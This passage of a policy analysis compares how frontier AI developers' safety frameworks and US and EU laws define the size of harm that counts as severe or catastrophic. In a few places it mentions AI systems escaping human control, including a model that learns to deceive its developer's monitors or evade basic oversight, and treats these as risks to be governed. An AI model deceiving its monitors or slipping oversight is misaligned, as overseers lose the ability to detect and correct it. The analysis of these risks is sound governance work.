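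Anthropic did give reasons for loosening other parts of the policy. In version 2.0 it wrote that detailed testing methods can become outdated, and on its policy page it listed a need for "more flexibility" among the lessons of the first year. In version 3.0 it wrote that it could not yet specify which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were "overly rigid". These reasons all concern tests and safeguards. Anthropic may have felt the same way about its definition of harm, but it did not make that argument.

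Two other explanations fit the timing. Version 2.0 tied safeguards directly to capability thresholds, so staff could apply most of the policy without deciding how many deaths count as a catastrophe. It also introduced the threshold for automated AI research, a danger that is hard to measure in deaths or dollars, as OpenAI's framework shows. Both explanations are inferences, and the drafters may simply have seen the figures as examples the policy didn't need.

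### What Anthropic gained and lost

The current wording can cover harms that can't be measured in deaths or dollars. Suppose a small group used AI to take permanent control of a major country without bloodshed, while its economy kept growing. Version 1.0 had no measure for this, since its examples were deaths and economic damage. Under version 3, the takeover would count as disrupting the global balance of power and perhaps as destabilizing global systems. Anthropic can also call a permanent loss of human control over AI systems an existential threat, even if it causes no deaths or economic losses. OpenAI's current figures do not clearly cover that case.

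But without a figure, outsiders no longer have a lower limit that they can check. A nerve gas attack that killed 3,000 people would have matched Anthropic's example in 2023, but it is much less clear that such an attack belongs among "the most severe potential harms from advanced AI". This may not matter much in practice for chemical and biological weapons, because Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, including automated filters for dangerous requests, whatever the size of a particular attack.

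The loss is greater for cyberattacks, which have no threshold of their own in version 3.1. An attack that cost $300 billion would clearly have met the dollar figure in version 1.0. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it would fundamentally destabilize global systems, because that depends on who bears the cost and how quickly they recover.

The lack of a lower limit on harm also makes estimates of likelihood harder to interpret. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reviewed the original policy and objected that some of its thresholds were difficult to translate into risk to society. Its *Responsible Scaling* recommended limits on absolute risk, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. Such a limit is only as precise as the word "catastrophe". Someone who takes the word to mean 5,000 deaths will estimate a much higher probability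 than someone who takes it to mean a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19.

Anthropic faces this problem in the regular Risk Reports it introduced with version 3.0, which it says "quantify risk across all our deployed models". Each report must include the company's criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess, so Anthropic could state a minimum size of harm there. For its most capable models, it must also give outside reviewers a nearly complete version if it has cut important information from the public one. The reviewers can judge whether the reasoning is sound, but they have no minimum size of harm in the policy to check it against. Anthropic acknowledges a similar difficulty with its flexible approach as a whole, because one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

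The history of the research threshold suggests that a number gives outsiders something definite to question, even if it does not settle how to apply the threshold. In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold at compressing two years of progress from the 2018–2024 period into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic publicly specified in version 3.1 that it meant progress. It revised the threshold again in July and conceded that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

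## How do Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon define severe harm?

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon don't appear to have ever put a death count or a dollar amount in their definitions of severe harm, whereas Anthropic began with figures and later dropped them. Google DeepMind refers to "expected harm", which combines severity with likelihood. Meta lists the outcomes it considers catastrophic, while Microsoft and Amazon refer broadly to public safety and describe the attacks that worry them.

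### Google DeepMind's four versions

Google DeepMind was the third frontier developer to adopt a safety framework, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary. The company published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) in May 2024, version 2.0 in February 2025, version 3.0 that September and version 3.1, apparently the latest, in April 2026. It calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and it has described the harm behind them in several ways:

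| Version | Biological and other weapons | High-impact cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | "Severe harm" by non-experts, or an "incident of high severity" by experts | "Severe attacks", such as those that disrupt critical national infrastructure |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | A "mass casualty event" | Attacks that become at least ten times cheaper |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |
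| 3.1 (April 2026) | Same as 3.0, plus a lower level for "significant but not severe harm" | Same as 3.0 |

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind also said that a very small number of biological agents could do harm "of an exceptional magnitude", and it worried that experts might use a model to enhance them or find others like them. The phrases suggest a rough ranking, but without a death count for any level. The company planned to release some models only with safeguards that would keep the number of incidents below a "prespecified amount". It didn't publish that amount, and a limit on the number of incidents wouldn't limit the harm from each one.

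Google DeepMind has come closest to indicating how large a severe harm would be in version 2.0, which used the term "mass casualty event." Emergency planners usually use the term for an event with more victims than local services can handle, which in a small town might mean a few dozen people. Google DeepMind probably meant something much larger, since its example was an attack with a self-replicating agent. It also warned that it didn't know how far its capability levels would translate into real-world harm.

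For cyberattacks, a model crossed version 2.0's threshold if it cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack to a tenth or less of what attackers would need with the AI tools of 2024. Staff could in principle test this without estimating how much damage any attack would do. A separate level covered models that drastically reduced the resources needed to attack organizations with weak security, even if each attack did modest damage.

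In version 3.0, Google DeepMind replaced these descriptions with the phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale", which it used for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A model reaches the weapons threshold if it gives attackers with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in" such harm. The company removed the mass casualty event, the tenfold fall in cost and the separate level for attacks on weakly defended organizations. It also removed the example of a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which had given the threshold for AI research a number.

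Google DeepMind explained its focus on severe harm but not the size at which severe harm begins. When it announced version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the framework addresses risks "in proportion to their severity" and that the company had sharpened its definitions. OpenAI's footnote contains a similar argument about attention, but it also leaves the size unexplained.

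### What "expected harm at severe scale" could mean

Additional expected harm is the harm to expect with the model minus the harm to expect without it. In a footnote, Google DeepMind specifies that "without" means a world with no generative AI. If a model changes only how likely various attacks are, the calculation is:

additional expected harm = Σ (pᵢ with the model − pᵢ without generative AI) × hᵢ

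Here pᵢ is the probability of attack i, hᵢ is the harm it would do, and Σ means adding up the results for all the attacks considered.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack would kill 10,000 people and a model raises its probability from 1% to 2%. The additional expected harm is 0.01 × 10,000, or 100 deaths. A model could also make the attack deadlier. If the probability stayed at 1% but the death toll rose from 10,000 to 50,000, the model would add 400 expected deaths.

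In this example, "at severe scale" could describe either the attack, which would kill 10,000 people if it happened, or the 100 expected deaths. The harm is severe on the first reading, which might be called the event reading. On the second, the average reading, it is severe only if 100 deaths are enough to count as severe.

The choice can reverse the result. The table assumes, again purely for illustration, that "severe" starts at 1,000 deaths.

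| What the model changes | Additional expected deaths | Severe on the event reading? | Severe on the average reading? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack that kills 10,000 becomes more likely by 1 in 100 | 100 | Yes | No |
| An attack that kills 10,000 becomes more likely by 1 in 5 | 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 200 extra attacks occur, each killing 10 | 2,000 | No | Yes |
| A pandemic that kills 10 million becomes more likely by 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | Yes | Yes |

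The choice of reading matters little for pandemics, because the possible toll is so high that even a small rise in probability makes the average harm large. It matters more for chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Under the average reading, thousands of small break-ins at poorly defended organizations could add up to severe harm, so the new level might still include the one that Google DeepMind removed in version 3.0. Under the event reading, those break-ins don't count unless one of them is severe by itself.

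Under the event reading, Google DeepMind would also need a second threshold, for how large a rise in probability warrants special safeguards. A model that raised the chance of the 10,000-death attack by one in a billion would add some expected harm from a severe event, but nobody would want to apply them because of it. The average reading needs no second threshold, because the expected harm that has to be severe already includes the rise in probability.

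The event reading is more likely, though Google DeepMind has not confirmed it in the framework. Google DeepMind defines its critical levels as those where a model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm", and in version 3.0 it made release depend on the increase in the "likelihood of severe harm". An event can have a likelihood, but an average already includes likelihood. The lower weapons level in version 3.1 concerns "attacks that could result in significant but not severe harm", which also makes severity a property of the attack. However, the grammar supports the average reading, because "at severe scale" follows "expected harm" rather than "attack". The average reading also suits the manipulation threshold, where the damage might come from many conversations instead of one event.

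Even an outsider who interpreted the phrase correctly would need more information to apply it. Google DeepMind doesn't specify a period, so 100 expected deaths could be the total for one year or for as long as people use the model. It also doesn't explain how to combine different kinds of harm. If a cyberattack would kill 20 people and cost $50 billion, someone has to decide how to combine the deaths and the dollars before calculating an average. The reference scenarios may answer some of these questions, since they presumably specify the attacker, the weapon and the target, but the framework doesn't include them.

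Google DeepMind compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether it reaches the capability threshold, but when deciding whether to release the model, it may consider what people can already do with other companies' models. Suppose a rival's poorly protected model already accounts for 95 of the 100 additional expected deaths. Google DeepMind's model could still cross the threshold, but releasing it would add only about five expected deaths, so the company could more easily judge the remaining risk acceptable.

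### The tier below "severe"

The meaning of "severe" became more important in 2026, when version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework added Tracked Capability Levels for models that could lead to "significant but not severe" harm. The company wrote that these levels capture risks that may appear before a model reaches its critical levels. For weapons, the tracked and critical levels both describe attackers with low to medium resources, but differ in the harm those attackers could do.

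The new glossary explains more than a dozen terms, including "low-risk external deployments" and "alert thresholds", but not "severe" or "significant". If a model could help someone carry out a poisoning that would kill 300 people, Google DeepMind would have to decide which of the two words applies without a published figure for either.

Google DeepMind's safeguards depend on whether it classes the harm as severe or significant. If the harm is severe, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk has fallen to an acceptable level, before an outside release. They also set alert thresholds to warn them when a model is approaching the critical level, and the company recommends a minimum level of security against theft. If the harm is only significant, the company still assesses the remaining risk and applies safeguards in proportion, but it doesn't require a safety case.

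The lower tier makes the framework less all-or-nothing than OpenAI's, at least for weapons, because an attack that falls short of "severe" can still trigger a formal process. Cyberattacks and manipulation have no such tier, so a model that enabled only "significant" harm in those fields would not reach any of the framework's levels. Google DeepMind wrote that it may add more levels as its threat models develop.

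A model also reaches the new tier when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control because it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight. Google DeepMind writes that unrestricted access to AI systems that automate AI research "could be catastrophic" if there were no effective defense against rapidly improving systems, but it doesn't define "catastrophic" in that context. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, it tracks these dangers without estimating deaths or dollar losses.

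### Meta's list of outcomes

Meta starts from specific disasters and works backwards to the abilities that could cause them. In Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025), published that February, the company defined catastrophic outcomes as those with "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful impacts on humanity". They also had to be a plausible direct result of access to frontier AI. Meta then named six:

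- AI carries out an entire break-in at a large company with excellent security.
- AI finds critical unknown flaws in popular, well-protected software and exploits them before defenders can fix them.
- Fraud and scams on a large scale cause "widespread economic damage" to people or companies.
- People with low or moderate skill obtain known biological or chemical weapons of "medium impact".
- Highly skilled people obtain biological weapons as dangerous as known "high-impact" agents.
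- Highly skilled people develop high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities.

Meta judges severity when it writes its list of outcomes, and its staff then ask whether a model could enable one of the threat scenarios attached to each outcome. With a numeric definition, staff would have to estimate whether a threat model would lead to enough deaths or losses. For the fraud outcome, the scenario is a model that automates scams such as "pig butchering", where a criminal spends weeks winning someone's trust and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. The model would have to run the whole scam for much less than criminals now pay for such services.

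Meta argued for starting with outcomes because the disasters people want to prevent change more slowly than AI abilities, so thresholds based on those disasters should last longer. It also said a list of outcomes would help it focus on the most urgent dangers and avoid treating a model as dangerous merely because someone could misuse one of its abilities. Meta did not explain how large an outcome had to be to make the list, although it wrote elsewhere in the document that quantifying risk is "an imperfect science".

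Not all of Meta's entries fit its general definition. If criminals broke into one company and stole its trade secrets, the company might never recover, but it would be odd to call that a devastating impact on humanity. Meta may have reasoned that a model capable of one such break-in could carry out thousands. In that case, the entry is a capability threshold and could become outdated as quickly as any other.

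Meta's criteria for including an outcome were much like the ones OpenAI adopted two months later. Both required harm to be "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable". The second requirement could exclude even very large fraud, yet Meta put fraud on its list. Meta may have focused on each victim's immediate loss, or it may not have applied the requirement strictly.

A list of outcomes can also miss harms that a numerical threshold would cover. In 2025, Meta's entries for highly skilled attackers covered only biological weapons. If a well-funded group of chemists had used a model to make a nerve agent and killed 5,000 people, the attack would have passed OpenAI's death threshold but would not have exactly matched any of Meta's six outcomes. Meta had reserved the right to add outcomes, but someone would first have had to notice the gap.

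### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier document in April 2026, adds chemical weapons to the entry on known high-impact agents. The general definition of a catastrophic outcome is unchanged, but all three cyber outcomes now refer to "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", so a break-in at a well-protected company is no longer enough by itself.

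This ties the cyber entries more closely to harm, but the threshold is unclear. "Large-scale casualties" sounds like a disaster, but "significant financial loss" could describe an attack that costs one company $50 million. Because the two are joined by "or", nobody has to be hurt. For fraud, Meta replaced "widespread economic damage" with "significant financial loss", which could lower the financial threshold. The general requirement of "large scale, devastating" harm presumably still applies, so $50 million is probably too little, but Meta doesn't specify an amount.

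One sign that a model has reached Meta's High level for cybersecurity is a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software. A flaw counts as critical if exploiting it would plausibly lead to widespread casualties or significant financial loss. Meta's testers therefore have to judge severity when they examine a particular flaw, whereas OpenAI mostly judges it when it chooses which fields to track.

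Meta also changed how much a model has to contribute to a threat scenario. In 2025, a model reached the Critical level if it would "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. The main test is now whether the model could "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being a "material factor". Meta also now judges whether an outcome is new by comparison with a world without general-purpose AI. Its earlier baseline was what people could do with existing tools, which could have risen with every new model.

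More models may cross the thresholds as a result, but Meta has made its stated responses less strict. It changed the response at the Critical level from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and at the High level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Meta's two new outcomes for loss of control don't mention casualties or money. They are losing the ability to evaluate an AI system's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Meta explains this choice more fully than it explains the scale of its other outcomes. It argues that many of the eventual harms may be impossible to foresee, but that many routes to them involve the failure of one or more of the same controls. It focuses on two controls that it can test today and assumes that a system that has escaped them would eventually cause catastrophic harm.

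That assumption makes the outcomes easier to test, but it also lets Meta call something catastrophic before anyone has been harmed. If a model learned to deceive the company's monitors and an engineer discovered this the next day, it might have done no damage. Meta partly avoids this problem by defining loss of control as a situation that people cannot feasibly reverse.

Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms fall outside its framework, for example because they unfold gradually, and leaves them to its other safety work. When Meta announced the new framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), it said it had broadened the types of risk it evaluates but gave no reason for a particular scale of harm. The change log doesn't mention the new wording on casualties and financial loss.

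### Microsoft and national security

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers model abilities that could "threaten national security or pose at-scale public safety risks". The first version, from a year earlier, used the same words. In one scenario, a model gives significant help to someone planning a highly disruptive or destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

Because Microsoft's definition refers to national security, it can cover harms that aren't measured in deaths or dollars. If a foreign government used a model to steal a country's submarine plans, Microsoft could treat the theft as a threat to national security even if nobody died and the economic damage was impossible to calculate. The phrase "at-scale public safety risks" is harder to interpret. It could cover contaminated water that makes 20,000 people mildly ill, or it might require many deaths.

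Microsoft sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk using "qualitative capability thresholds". It says these offer flexibility across different models and contexts while people are still learning how to assess frontier risks. Microsoft defends using words instead of numbers more clearly than Google DeepMind or Meta does. However, its defense covers only how it measures a model's abilities, and it doesn't separately explain why it set the severity of harm where it did. A company could keep flexible tests of ability and still say that it is trying to prevent attacks that kill more than 1,000 people.

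Microsoft also judges a model by how much help it provides beyond existing tools, including AI models that anyone can download. If one of those models already taught novices to make a nerve agent, an equally capable Microsoft model might add almost nothing to what existing tools provide. Google DeepMind, by contrast, would compare the same model with a world without generative AI, so all of its help would count towards the company's capability threshold. Two companies could therefore agree that an attack was severe but disagree about whether their models had contributed to it.

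### Amazon and the non-expert

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) concerns abilities that could cause "severe public safety risks". Amazon also says these abilities could cause "significant harm to the public" if misused. It seems to treat the two phrases as equivalent, whereas Google DeepMind now uses "significant" for harm that is not severe. Harm described as "significant" can therefore trigger the main safeguards at Amazon but only the lower tier at Google DeepMind.

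In Amazon's weapons scenario, a model gives expert-level, interactive instruction that enables a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear). Amazon sets no minimum number of people the weapon must be able to kill, and the word "reliably" restricts only how well the model must work. Read literally, the threshold covers a homemade chlorine device that might kill five people as well as an engineered virus.

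Amazon gives no reason for its scale of harm. It says its framework is for severe risks that are unique to frontier models and need specialized tests and safeguards, and that its wider responsible AI program handles other risks. In a report to the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, Amazon answered a question about how it defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks", by referring to the capability thresholds in its framework.

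Amazon's reasoning is somewhat circular, because it uses the possibility of severe harm to explain why an ability needs a threshold, then uses the thresholds to identify the risks. This may cause few problems for weapons in practice, since staff don't need to decide how many deaths are severe to test whether a model enables a non-expert to make one. It would be more of a problem if Amazon had to decide whether to add a new field, because the framework sets no minimum level of harm.

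### The industry's shared reasons

All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, either directly or through a parent company. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the risks that frameworks cover as those that could have severe, large-scale effects, with a "credible pathway to extreme harm" and consequences that could be immediate or irreversible.

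Referring to severity doesn't define how much harm is severe. Speed and irreversibility are a better starting point, because they give a company a reason to act before the harm occurs instead of waiting to learn from it. But they don't set a minimum amount of harm either. A poison can kill thirty people immediately and irreversibly, and neither the Forum's criteria nor Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks make clear whether thirty deaths would count as severe harm.

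## Where do the legal figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from?

Both figures come from SB 53, a California law on AI transparency that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York adopted them the following March. California's legislators used other numbers before settling on these, and their records show roughly when each one changed. But nobody seems to have explained on the record why the threshold is more than 50 people rather than more than 100.

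### The vetoed bill of 2024

State senator Scott Wiener's first attempt at regulating frontier AI, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". In the text that lawmakers passed in August 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), four kinds of harm qualified:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
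- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill did not define "mass casualties". It therefore had a number for money and only words for people, as OpenAI's 2023 definition did.

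The $500 million figure was in the bill by March 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for a hearing that April, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), lists the figure for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes but mentions casualties only for weapons. An attack on hospital computers that killed 400 patients and did $50 million in damage could have qualified only under the clause on comparable harms. By August, lawmakers had added mass casualties to the cyberattack and autonomous crime categories.

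Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the passages of his veto message that legislative staff later quoted, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether people used them in high-risk settings. He did not object there to the amount of harm the bill specified. He then convened a group of experts, who in June 2025 advised policymakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from tools such as search engines.

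### From 100 people to 50

Under Wiener's next bill, SB 53, developers would have to publish their safety practices rather than face restrictions on releases. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the bill's threshold as of 16 July 2025 as death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". Committee staff wrote that the high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations". This reason for a high number is much like the one in OpenAI's footnote, and it doesn't explain the choice of 100.

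By 2 September the casualty figure had been halved to 50. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis of that day's version, gives the new figure without comment. The California Legislature's later *SB 53 (Wiener)* analysis (2025), which covers the 5 September version, lists 13 recent amendments. The list includes small changes, such as removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, but omits the change to the casualty figure.

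The privacy committee reviewed the bill again on 11 September. In its second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), staff gave nearly the same list but described the items as ways lawmakers had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Lowering the number of people widens the definition, so it would not have belonged on that list. Staff also dropped the sentence about "the most dire situations".

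At the hearing that day, Wiener said he had worked intensively with "stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, likewise said the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. But no one mentions the change from 100 to 50 in CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The public record therefore doesn't show who asked for it, though letters or private drafts may contain an explanation.

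The bill's supporters may have got the lower number of people in return for accepting other changes to the definition, most of which made it harder to meet. This would fit the timing, since the changes were all made between July and September, but there is no direct evidence for it.

The numbers don't seem to come from a calculation either. The July figures work out at $10 million per person, which is not far from the value US agencies place on preventing a death, but the bill counted injuries too. Lawmakers then halved the number of people and left the dollar figure alone, which doubled the ratio. Even if the original figures were calculated together, the final ones apparently weren't.

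### What the final definition requires

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm of the required size. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of several things listed in the law.

The law counts serious injuries as well as deaths, although staff summaries of the bill refer to "more than 50 deaths". An explosion that killed nobody and left 51 people with severe burns would meet the threshold. The law doesn't define "serious injury", so people could disagree about whether to count someone who spent two nights in hospital. The thresholds for people and money are separate, so an attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither. Most people would still consider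 it worse than an attack that destroyed $1.1 billion of property and hurt no one.

The $1 billion must be damage to, or loss of, property, which may be "tangible or intangible", so stolen funds can probably count as well as burned buildings. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count. If hackers stole $300 million from a bank and its shares then lost $5 billion in value, the loss under the law would be $300 million. Lost sales may not count either.

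SB 1047 would have raised its dollar figures each year with inflation. SB 53 has no such rule, so its $1 billion threshold will gradually fall in real terms. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in 2035 would be worth about $740 million in 2025 money. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but not to the $1 billion threshold.

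The developer's work has to contribute materially to the harm, but it doesn't have to be the only or main cause. This test is easier to meet than the one in Meta's 2025 framework, which was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a disaster.

**Conduct.** The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
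- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

In the committee's second analysis, staff linked this list to the experts' advice on marginal risk and argued that each item would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed.

The list probably excludes more incidents than the death and dollar thresholds do. Suppose a criminal gang used a model to write malware and plan an attack, approved every step, and caused $3 billion in property damage. The July version would have covered this, because it included models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final law probably doesn't, because people supervised the model throughout, although expert-level help from a model is enough for weapons.

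Besides losses in share value, the law excludes three sources of risk. The first is information that the public could find elsewhere in much the same form, not counting other foundation models (the law's term for general-purpose AI models). A developer can therefore point to a textbook as another source, but not to a rival's chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic take the same approach. The second is lawful activity of the federal government, and the third is harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

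The numbers did not satisfy critics who wanted a clearer definition. In a letter quoted in the 2 September analysis, the trade group Chamber of Progress called "catastrophic risk" vague and said it lacked objective thresholds. The group was concerned about how likely a harm had to be and about abstract dangers such as a model evading human control, and a figure of 50 people settles neither point.

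SB 53 uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to determine which risks a company must assess and plan for, but its threshold for reporting incidents is much lower. Developers must report a loss of control over a frontier model, or the theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), if either causes even one death or bodily injury.

### What counts as a single incident?

In July, SB 53 covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By 5 September only "single incident" remained. The legislative analyses don't explain the deletion, and the law doesn't define "incident".

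Sometimes it is fairly clear that many deaths belong to a single incident. If terrorists release a pathogen once and people in thirty countries die over the next two years, all the deaths result from one act, and it would be strange to treat each infection as a separate incident.

Cyberattacks are more difficult. Here are three ways in which an AI agent working without supervision could do $2 billion in damage to property:

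| What the agent does | July wording | Final wording |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys one company's systems, at a cost of $2 billion | Counts | Counts |
| Releases one self-spreading program that costs 20,000 companies $100,000 each | Counts | Probably counts, if the release is the incident |
| Breaks into 20,000 companies one by one over a year, at $100,000 each | Probably counts, as a scheme or course of conduct | Probably doesn't count |

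The total damage is the same each time. In the second case, counting incidents by cause gives one, while counting by victim gives 20,000. Insurers have had similar disputes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers went to court over whether two planes hitting two towers made one "occurrence" or two, with billions of dollars at stake.

The single-incident rule has a reasonable justification, although lawmakers don't appear to have offered it. If separate cases could be added together, a model with hundreds of millions of users could contribute to 51 serious injuries fairly quickly, and the word "catastrophic" would lose its meaning. However, the list of conduct already excludes most of those cases, since few would involve weapons, unsupervised crimes or a model that escapes control. The rule therefore matters most for repeated crimes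 by autonomous systems, where the damage is spread across many incidents.

SB 1047 was broader on this point. Its critical infrastructure category expressly included a "series of cyberattacks", so damage from several attacks could be added together.

### New York's two versions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with figures almost identical to those in California's July bill. The version that passed in June 2025, published by the New York State Senate, set the threshold for critical harm at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages to "rights in money or property". A briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), describes the act as inspired by SB 1047. SB 53 also uses the phrase "rights in money or property", which suggests that the drafters of both bills worked from common language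 too, though it doesn't show who wrote the phrase first.

The threshold had stronger consequences in New York. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, developers could not deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The harm had to come from a weapon or a crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention, but it did not have to come from a single incident.

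Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the act unless California's text replaced it. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that adopted much of the California law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The new definition in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* follows SB 53 almost word for word.

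| Text | People | Money | Must the harm come from a single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, passed August 2024 and vetoed | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million in damage | No |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | No |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | An incident, scheme or course of conduct |
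| SB 53, signed September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | Yes |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Same as the signed SB 53 | Same as the signed SB 53 | Yes |

New York's figure of 50 therefore comes from California's law, though the origin of California's own figure is unclear. Hochul wanted to match that law, and the new number came with the rest of the text, so the shared figures don't show that two legislatures independently concluded that 50 was the right number. The amendments also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

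### Systemic risk in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act sets no threshold comparable to 50 people or $1 billion. It regulates "systemic risk", which it defines as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale.

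The act's numerical thresholds apply to models rather than harm, so a model can fall under the rules before anyone has estimated how many people it could harm. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Regulators can also consider other measures, such as whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

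The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. It also lists features that make a risk more likely to be systemic, such as harm that spreads quickly or is hard to reverse. Signatories set their own measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain which level of risk they would accept.

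This approach can cover damage that California's definition leaves out. A model that manipulated millions of voters without injuring anyone or destroying any property could pose a systemic risk in Europe but not a catastrophic one in California. But neither the act nor the code gives a number that would tell a European developer whether a chemical attack with sixty victims is large enough to count as a systemic risk. Staff in California said SB 53 drew inspiration from the AI Act, but lawmakers did not borrow the act's definition of risk.

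### Why might a law start lower than a company?

If we take OpenAI's figures as 2,000 people and $200 billion, California's thresholds are about 40 times lower for people and 200 times lower for money. The gap in money is probably somewhat smaller in practice, because California counts only property damage while OpenAI counts all economic damage.

The reasons lawmakers gave for SB 53 concern the law's purpose. In the bill's opening findings, they wrote that voluntary reporting by developers was inconsistent, that the government needed timely information about incidents, and that the public should hear about "serious risks and harms" from the most advanced systems. Wiener told the September hearing that the bill was "very light touch". Lawmakers did not present 50 as a low number, and these statements do not explain any particular figure or compare it with OpenAI's.

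Light duties can't be the whole reason SB 53's threshold is lower than OpenAI's. SB 53 does mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents, while crossing a threshold in OpenAI's framework can delay a product. But SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act could both have blocked a release, and their figures were also far below OpenAI's.

The difference in responsibilities seems more important. OpenAI can leave smaller harms to its other teams, but if an attack kills sixty people, a state government has to deal with the hospitals, the police investigation and the public anger, whether or not a company considers the attack severe. The government also has reason to want information from a medium-sized disaster before a larger one happens.

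Enforcement may push in the same direction, because an attorney general who takes a company to court needs a definition that a judge can apply. That favors a figure such as "more than 50" over "thousands", though a state could just as easily have written "more than 5,000". Companies have an incentive to promise less, because under SB 53 a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published framework. Each harm it voluntarily adds to that framework is another commitment it could be fined for breaking.

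## How do developers use the lower legal figures alongside their own definitions?

OpenAI has had two definitions of severe harm since 28 May 2026, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework. A gas attack that killed sixty people would be large enough to count under that framework, but far too small for the Preparedness Framework, whose threshold is in the thousands. OpenAI (2026) said the newer framework explains how its practices fit legal requirements such as SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

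Anthropic also has both a legal document and a voluntary policy. xAI added California's definition to its only framework and later removed it. Microsoft revised its framework for the new laws but did not adopt their figures.

### OpenAI's two meanings of "severe harm"

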